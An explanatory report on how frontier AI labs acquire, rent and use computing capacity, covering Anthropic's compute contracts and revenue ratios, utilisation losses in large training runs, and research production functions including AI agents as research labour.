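Renting spares a lab most of the upfront cost of computing capacity. Anthropic spent only $482 million on physical assets in the first half of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, solo 482 milioni di capex ma 782 miliardi di leasing*. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in that period. A company that buys chips pays for them upfront, then records the expense as depreciation over the years it uses them. The Colossus data center required about $6 billion of capital spending in 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, SpaceX's depreciation on AI chips rose by $1.67 billion, and its other spending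 on AI infrastructure and cloud computing rose by about $1.85 billion. SpaceX invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes rockets and satellites.

Over time, owning chips is cheaper than renting them, especially for a company that designs its own. Epoch AI suggests that Google pays less than $1 per hour for the computing power of one H100. Customers who signed three-year rental contracts for Nvidia chips in August 2025 paid $1.30 to $1.60 per hour.

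The table compares what each company owned with what was running, in millions of H100-equivalents. It also shows how fast each lab's own compute grew. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Lab | Owned by the lab or its parent, December 2025 | Running, December 2025 | Used by the lab, December 2024 | Growth in the lab's use during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | – | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) | 4.5-fold |
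| Google DeepMind | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 3.42 (2.62–4.55) | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | Almost none | – | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) | 1.72 (1.31–2.29) | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.55 (0.55–0.71) | 0.55 (0.55–0.71) | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 3.1-fold |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases most of its ownership figures on chip vendors' reported sales. For SpaceX, it counts operating data centres, so the two columns match. To estimate what a lab uses, Epoch AI starts from the best disclosed figure and draws many random values for each uncertain step. It reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

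Press reports of Anthropic's annual cloud bills imply that it was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents running all year. The same kind of calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI derived from electrical power.

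The wide ranges for the labs at Google and Meta come mostly from uncertainty about the share of the parent's chips that each lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's running chips (range 32% to 67%) and that Meta's lab gets about 52% of Meta's (range 33% to 81%), though it calls part of this guesswork.

Newer figures are patchier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was aiming for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Two people familiar with Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and wanted to double that in 2027. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. After the rental to Anthropic, SpaceX had around 1.1 million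 left for its own lab, and it was due to rent about 280,000 of those to Google from October.

### From order to running chips

Chips come into use weeks or months after a vendor records the sale, because they must first be assembled into servers, shipped and connected in a data centre. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new type of chip can add to the delay. Early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after cloud companies had received the servers.

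When a company's chip total is growing fast, even a short delay between acquiring chips and running them leaves many idle. If the total triples every year, it grows by about 32% a quarter, so a three-month delay leaves about 24% of the chips idle. Google's total grew faster than that in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 31% of the chips Google owned at the end of the year were not yet running.

Building capacity takes longer. At Colossus 1, the first 100,000 chips were running in September 2024 and the second 100,000 by about February 2025. Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. SpaceX needed five to eight months for each step, and it had begun preparing some of these sites well before the chips arrived.

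A renter also has to wait if the data centre doesn't exist yet. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* reported that the deal would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. The equipment in the $63 billion leasing deal will start to arrive in 2027. Anthropic has also reserved TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

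Money can't always speed up the electricity supply. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply-chain problems could delay connecting data centres to power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described a "huge shortage" of power and labour. The company looked into converting old coal plants and factories. It also committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report cited in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

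The quickest option is to rent a data centre that is already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this costs more. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is around three times the hourly price of a three-year contract in August 2025.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is the most detailed account of how a lab buys computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* covers each contract.

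| Supplier | Amount, billions of dollars | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About 161.2 | Five-year leases, from 2026 and 2027 | Only on default |
| Google and other TPU providers | 125–150, estimated | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least 114.5 | April 2026–July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
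| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026–April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026–May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | In part |
| AMD | Over 20 | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google and Amazon even if it doesn't use the capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes an earlier draft in which Anthropic told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

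At the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures reported in the newsletter thezvi. It held this much partly because customers' payments covered most of its costs, and partly because some of the money had only just arrived, in a funding round announced in May. Yet Anthropic said in the prospectus that customers wanted more compute than it had. It was short of chips because it had not ordered enough a year or more earlier. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei had described future demand as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake.

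A rich lab can shorten the wait for computing capacity by renting chips, but only as far as other companies have chips to spare. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of that quarter's compute bill. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This spending, together with $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

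### Why the totals differ

Newspapers published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they added up different contracts. Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft. That figure matches the sum of six contracts in the draft: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up 80% of the total, and Anthropic described the same share as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

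A month later, The New York Times counted up to $807 billion in the public version, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. The upper end of Tom's Hardware's list gives the same total. Of the extra $289 billion, about $53 billion came from larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google, and $86 billion came from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. The remaining $150 billion is the upper estimate for TPUs due from 2028. The $807 billion therefore includes guaranteed minimums, upper limits and payments that depend on delivery.

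Anthropic put its own total at $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Both figures run to 2045 and include agreements that the October prospectus mentioned without describing. They exclude another $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Including those would bring the total above $1 trillion.

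Whether Anthropic can pay depends more on when the payments are due than on their total. About $447.5 billion is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, less than a third of the cash Anthropic held after its listing.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic took in $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That spending covers research on future models as well as serving customers. Anthropic attributes the rise to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The cost of that capacity was largely set before customers arrived, so when demand jumped, revenue rose much faster than spending. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue grew by 144% and compute spending by about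 two-thirds.

The ratio therefore depends on both how efficiently the models run and how demand compares with an earlier forecast. It looks best when a lab has ordered too few chips, and the shortage can make the business seem more profitable than it would be with enough. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid high prices to cover part of its shortage, and the ratio fell to about $1.71. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

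If demand falls short, the same contracts could cost Anthropic more than its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Revenue in the third quarter ran at about $68 billion a year. If it stayed there, Anthropic would have 66 cents of revenue for each dollar spent under those five contracts. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would save about $37 billion a year, but the other four would still use up nearly all the revenue. To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to spending with all five contracts, Anthropic would need about $176 billion a year in revenue.

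Customers have not committed to spending that much. Usage-based sales accounted for 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and five customers brought in about a quarter of the total. Revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts alone reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* says demand for Claude Code and other products may be nearing saturation. However, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, about a fifth above the third quarter's rate, which suggests otherwise.

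### Limits on what money can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Long before then, the two labs would have to outbid most other users or wait for new factories. The hourly price of an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

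Chinese labs also face US export controls, which bar Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China. Chinese companies have therefore bought weaker versions designed to meet the rules, along with Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership include both but exclude smuggled chips. Ownership also understates what Chinese labs can use, because they can rent chips in data centres abroad.

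The United States has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026 by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect will be smaller if the US government grants some licences. But Moonshot can't avoid the delay just by offering a higher price for computing power, as Anthropic did when it ran short.

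## How installed chips become useful computation

A lab never gets all the computing power its chips are rated for. Some chips lack electricity or cooling, some have no work to do, and busy chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A good result for a large training run is about 40% of the chips' peak speed. In spring 2026, SpaceX's AI division reportedly got about 11%.

### From megawatts to model FLOP utilisation

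Companies usually announce a data centre's nameplate capacity, which is the power it draws at full use. For xAI's Colossus 1, this is about 340 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Some of the installed chips may be switched off, however. In September 2025, xAI had removed some of the site's chillers, and a new substation still appeared to be unconnected. Epoch AI estimates that the site could run only 268 megawatts of equipment until early November, which would have left about a quarter of its computing power switched off.

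A lab also holds back some working chips from a training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the start-up trained its first open-weight model, Beam, on Nvidia's GB300 chips, which come in racks of 72. Reflection assigned 64 chips in each rack to the training run, while the other eight did less urgent work and served as spares. The run used 6,144 chips, so the racks must have held about 6,900.

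Even an assigned chip may be idle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median GPU utilisation of about 52% in Microsoft's production clusters. GPU utilisation normally means the share of time a chip is running anything, however inefficiently.

Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is much stricter. It compares the operations the model needs with the most the chips could perform:

*MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second)*

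Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes six operations per parameter, so each token needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Reflection puts a chip's peak at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, enough to process about 16,000 tokens per second. The run's steady model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of that peak used for the model's training operations, was 21%, so each chip processed about 3,400 tokens per second.

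MFU leaves out operations that a chip repeats to save memory, so a chip can be busy all the time and still have a low MFU. A fast chip with a low MFU can also do more useful operations per second than a slow chip with a high one. At 21%, each of Reflection's chips did about 470 trillion, compared with about 400 trillion for an H100 at 40%.

### Why large training runs lose efficiency

In a large training run, thousands of chips split the work, each handling part of the data, part of the model, or both. At each step, they combine their results to update the model. None can start the next step until the update is complete, so one late chip delays all the others.

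Communication takes up time even when every chip works properly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dividing a model's parameters among 64 chips adds 10–15% in communication overhead. Developers also divide the model's layers into stages. Data passes through the stages from first to last, and corrections to the model then pass back in reverse. The last stage waits at the start and end of each batch, and the first waits in the middle. With four stages, this waiting adds another 15–25% in overhead.

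Slow links make the waiting worse. Each chip in one of Reflection's racks can send about 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in the same rack, but only 50 gigabytes per second to chips in other racks. Reflection therefore kept the heaviest traffic inside racks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

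Training on long texts lowers MFU further. Reflection's MFU fell to 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with 512,000. Part of this drop occurs because Reflection's formula leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to earlier ones. These operations make up more of the work as texts get longer.

Hardware failures can stop a training run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

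Reflection restarted its run 103 times in 21.9 days. Detecting a typical failure and rescheduling the job took 5.5 minutes, and restarting training took another 4.2. The chips then took about half an hour to return to 90% of their normal speed. Reflection lost roughly an hour per restart, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. A run with 100,000 chips could never reach full speed if it stopped every half hour and recovered this slowly, so developers at that scale need to repair failures without restarting the whole run.

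Some faults are hard to notice. A broken network card made Reflection's job hang instead of crash, because a bug in Nvidia's communication software hid the error. A chip can also produce wrong results without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while Google trained Gemini. Meta blamed the same problem for six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training.

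### What skilled engineers can recover

Reflection uses goodput to measure the time lost to failures. Goodput is the share of a run's total time spent on steps that contribute to the final model. It was 77.0% for the whole run, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Engineers relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps, after changing when alerts went off and how often the system saved its progress, and improving the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the same chips did about a quarter more training per day. The final part lasted only 3.4 days, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

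Other gains came from making each step faster. One small program, which rescales numbers between the model's layers, took up so much of each chip that data transfers had to wait. Replacing it shortened every step by 10%. Reflection also found that computers paused at different moments to clear unused memory, and each pause could hold up the whole run. Its engineers made all the computers pause together every 50 steps.

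The average MFU was 18%, including the slow periods after restarts. Multiplying this by goodput gives about 14% of peak for the whole 21.9 days. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which suggests a similar figure of 13% of what the chips could have performed at peak speed in that time.

Good engineers can recover much of the compute a lab loses to software, poor job placement and slow restarts. They can do less about the building and its surroundings. Several power failures shut down Reflection's entire fleet, and no software could have kept it running. Decisions about which chips to buy and where to put them are also hard to reverse, as SpaceX found with Colossus 1.

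### The technical troubles of Colossus 1

xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in April 2024. The company said it built the data centre in 122 days. The Information wrote at the time that this might not be completely true, but Epoch AI's timeline, which relies partly on the company's own statements, has 100,000 chips online by 2 September, a little over four months after work began. The site had a grid connection of only 8 megawatts when it opened, so xAI installed a dozen or so gas turbines to supply the rest, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. The speed alarmed rivals such as OpenAI. Employees of one competing data-centre company flew over the site to photograph it, according to The Information.

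xAI then added newer chips as it could get them. By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. In July it added GB200s. Epoch AI counts 30,000 of these, while the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities counts 20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok*. The bank's analysts argue that the mixture made the site inefficient for training, because the GB200s had to wait for the H100s.

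The mixture of chips can't have caused most of the inefficiency within Colossus 1. Epoch AI treats an H200 as equal to an H100 in computing speed, so about 200,000 of the 230,000 chips it counts were equally fast. If the rest, which were GB200s, had worked only as fast as H100s, the site would have lost about 17% of its computing power. xAI could also have left the GB200s out of its largest jobs.

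Connecting Colossus 1 to newer sites was much harder. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster. The other two were more than ten miles from Colossus 1. People familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, said that data took too long to travel between the sites and that Colossus 1's ageing network made this worse. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

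Light crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so distance alone adds little delay to each exchange. But chips may exchange data many times in a training step, and older or lower-capacity links slow each exchange.

The difference between chips also mattered more across sites, because the other two sites mainly had Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. Suppose SpaceX had divided a job equally among the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. Each GB200 would have finished its share in about 40% of the time an H100 took, then waited for the H100s to finish, so all the chips together would have had the computing power of only 340,000 H100s. The 110,000 GB200s alone could have matched 278,000 H100s, so adding all of Colossus 1 would have gained only 22%, before any losses on the links. Engineers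 can give faster chips more of the work, but that makes it harder to balance memory and data traffic.

SpaceX decided that Colossus 1 would be more valuable to other companies than to its own researchers. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to the passage of its share prospectus that Willison reproduced. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has only two types of chip, the closely related B200 and B300.

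SpaceX's AI division also built Colossus 2 quickly. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* calculates that the division installed about 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install as much. By September 2026, however, Musk had put rocket engineers in charge of the data centres, and their approach was very different from his usual "move fast" philosophy, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*.

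### What the 11% figure measures

The 11% figure comes from an internal xAI memo that Business Insider first reported. A person who had seen the data told The Information that MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's article, appeared on 1 May, a few days before the deal with Anthropic. The figure covers all of the division's roughly 500,000 chips. Tom's Hardware later applied it to Colossus 1 alone, which has no published MFU. Ludlow says only that SpaceX was not fully using the site.

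xAI's reported MFU of 11% could mean that all 550,000 of its GPUs were running at 11% of their peak, or that half were idle while the others ran at 22%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* presents the figure as if about 60,000 chips were in use and the rest were idle, which MFU can't show.

The comparison with 40% comes from a researcher at a rival lab, who told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed that level. If Colossus 1 ran at the fleet's average, its 220,000 chips did as much useful work as 60,500 equal chips at 40%:

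*220,000 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40 = 60,500*

The equivalent for the whole fleet is 137,500 chips. Doubling MFU to 22% would have given the division as much extra computation as buying another 500,000 chips.

Published utilisation figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Chips | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI division, about 500,000 | About 11% | MFU of the whole fleet over recent weeks | The Information |
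| Meta and Google | 43–46% | Utilisation of their fleets | Wccftech |
| ByteDance's MegaScale, 12,288 | 55.2% | MFU while training one model | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 | 21% | MFU at steady speed in pretraining | Reflection AI |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 | About 14% | Average MFU multiplied by goodput | Calculated from Reflection AI |
| Microsoft's production clusters | About 52% | Median GPU utilisation | *From Detection to Recovery* |

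The Information attributes low utilisation partly to the way researchers work. They use many chips for an experiment, then far fewer while they study the results and decide what to do next. If the memo's average included these quiet periods, it may be fairer to compare it with Reflection's 14% for a whole run than with the 40% or more that a lab can reach while a job is running smoothly. A fleet-wide average may also include reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assume a lower MFU than for pretraining. Still, the rival researcher called 11% "appallingly low", and xAI had a reputation for setting up its chips the way Nvidia recommends.

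Higher utilisation doesn't always mean more progress. According to the May summary, some teams reran tests they had already finished to make their usage look better. The summary is a weak source for this, but teams have a clear incentive to do it when managers judge them by how busy their chips are.

### Why the same chips can serve inference

A company serving a finished model runs many copies of it, each on its own small group of chips. The chips within a group still need fast links, but the groups don't have to wait for one another. A group of H100s may answer more slowly than a group of GB200s, but it doesn't slow the GB200s down. The operator can also give older chips smaller models or less urgent requests. Links between distant sites matter little, because each site can answer requests on its own.

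Chip failures also disrupt inference less than training. When chips running Beam failed, Reflection could usually replace them while the rest kept working, but a failure in the part of the system that updated the model forced the whole job to restart. Demand for inference is steadier than demand for experiments, according to The Information. Colossus 1 therefore suited Anthropic, which wanted it mainly for serving customers.

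Reinforcement learning also consists mostly of running the model. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for this stage. For each chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran it, so about 80–84% of the chips did inference. Older chips at a separate site could do some of this work if the links were fast enough to deliver each new version of the model. SpaceX might have been able to use Colossus 1 this way when training Grok, even if the site was poorly suited to one giant pretraining run.

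## How labs divide compute and combine it with researchers

In a given week, a lab has a roughly fixed number of chips to divide between serving customers, the next training run and experiments. Only serving customers brings in money immediately. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Because Anthropic is short of capacity, many of the chips its researchers use could serve paying customers instead.

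### What Anthropic spends on research and on customers

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. It did not disclose how it divided the rest, an amount that Tom's Hardware estimated from the accounts.

| Use | First half of 2025, billions of dollars | First half of 2026, billions of dollars | Basis |
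|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude | At most 0.12 | At most 0.64 | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | Estimate |

Paying customers therefore accounted for at most 27% of the total, down from 44% a year earlier, while research and training accounted for at least 66%. Nobody outside the company can separate final training runs from experiments, or either from Anthropic employees' use of Claude.

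Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving its models brought in $6.84 of revenue, up from $1.14 a year earlier. At that rate, moving a tenth of its research compute to serving customers would have earned it about $4 billion more in six months. The true figure is probably lower, because additional customers may pay less than the average one, but Anthropic still gave up a lot of revenue to develop future models.

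The best breakdown for OpenAI is the older one from Denain and Wu and Epoch AI. In it, final training runs took about a tenth of research spending in 2024, and research's share of all compute fell to about half in 2025. Anthropic's research share rose over roughly the following year, even though its customers were short of capacity. This was partly because serving became cheaper, with Anthropic's revenue growing 14-fold while its serving costs grew only 2.3-fold.

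Compute spending has since exceeded all these figures. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

### How quickly chips change jobs

A lab can move chips from one research project to another within a week, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On 7 August the company restricted work on its unreleased Astra model after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

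These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in this kind of work, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers found other uses for nearly all the idle capacity within a week. OpenAI did not report whether the replacement work was as valuable. It probably wasn't, because researchers would otherwise have been doing it already.

### Why experiments need so much compute

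A large training run uses a big share of a lab's chips for weeks or months, so researchers first test a new method on small models. OpenAI says that before an idea reaches a core training run, researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale and look for bugs. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

Small tests can also mislead, as Gundlach and colleagues showed in their work on the Transformer, so the most promising ideas need larger, more expensive tests.

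The amount of compute per researcher limits how many ideas a lab can try. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research compute as on its final training runs. That would have paid for nine experiments at full size, or 9,000 at a thousandth of the size. Divided among 1,000 researchers, the 9,000 small experiments come to nine each for the year, with no compute left to test the best ideas at a larger scale. The actual number would have been lower, because the same budget also covered synthetic data and unreleased models.

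Anthropic now has a lot of compute per employee. If research and training still took 66% of its compute in the third quarter of 2026, they cost about $5 million a year for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 285 H100s running continuously per employee. Many employees work in sales or administration, so the amount per researcher is higher. But if Anthropic doubled its research staff without adding chips, each researcher would have half as much compute.

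### A production function for AI research

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research. The inputs are research compute, K, and labour, L, which together produce research effort, F:

*F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

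The number γ is the weight on compute. Research effort then improves a lab's methods, A, at this rate:

*rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ*

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as methods improve, and λ is at most 1 because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab doing the same research as cheaply as possible will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a lab with few chips can compensate by hiring more researchers to choose and design its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra chips soon stop helping unless the lab also hires. When σ is zero, the lab needs them in a fixed proportion,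 as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road.

The next table shows how research effort changes when compute grows and staff stays constant. Compute, staff and effort all start at 1, and compute and staff have equal weight (γ = 0.5).

| Compute | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 1.82 | 1 |
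| 100 times as much | 35 | 1.98 | 1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding compute alone can at most double the effort. A single doubling of compute, though, has a similar effect whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2.58. Because the weights are equal, the table also applies to extra labour with compute held fixed. A lab planning next year's hiring doesn't need to know the exact elasticity, as long as it isn't close to zero. The elasticity matters far more when one input grows a hundredfold, as labour might if AI systems could do all of a researcher's work.

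### Two estimates with opposite results

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. For each, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If labs used much more compute per employee when it became cheaper relative to wages, σ must be high.

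The first version of their model uses compute as it stands and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. The second replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model:

*near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute*

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If they can reliably predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of its size, x is 1,000. This version gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make experiments and researchers near-perfect complements.

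The results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. A single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more operations per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each run became more expensive relative to wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably can't easily do without it.

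If a lab doubles its research compute and keeps the same staff, research effort rises by 47% in the first version, with equal weights. In the second version, with an elasticity of zero, effort stays the same, because the lab can run twice as many near-frontier experiments but has nobody to make use of the extra ones. If the lab also doubles the size of its largest training run, it can't run more of these experiments, because each now needs twice as much compute.

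The data don't show which of the two versions is right, and the figures for research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. (Denain and Wu's figures are probably so different because they count only the final runs of released models as training.) An error in the ratio doesn't distort the results if it is the same factor for every lab and year, but it does if the factor varies. In the second version, a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

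The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The first estimate is less stable than the second. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which would make compute and researchers mild complements. With data from 2020 onwards it is 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. The second version gives values close to zero or below in every check. This consistency is some evidence for the second version, as is the finding that important methods only helped in large training runs. Labs also spend billions on experiments, which they would have little reason to do if they could test everything on tiny models.

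### AI agents as research staff

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. When agents do research, a lab can turn chips into labour. Whitfill and Wu write total labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies the lab's inference chips can run. Better methods reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which was reasonable then but no longer describes a frontier lab.

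In November 2026, OpenAI published a second post titled *Research acceleration*, which reported on its own agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

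| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for serving models | 25% |

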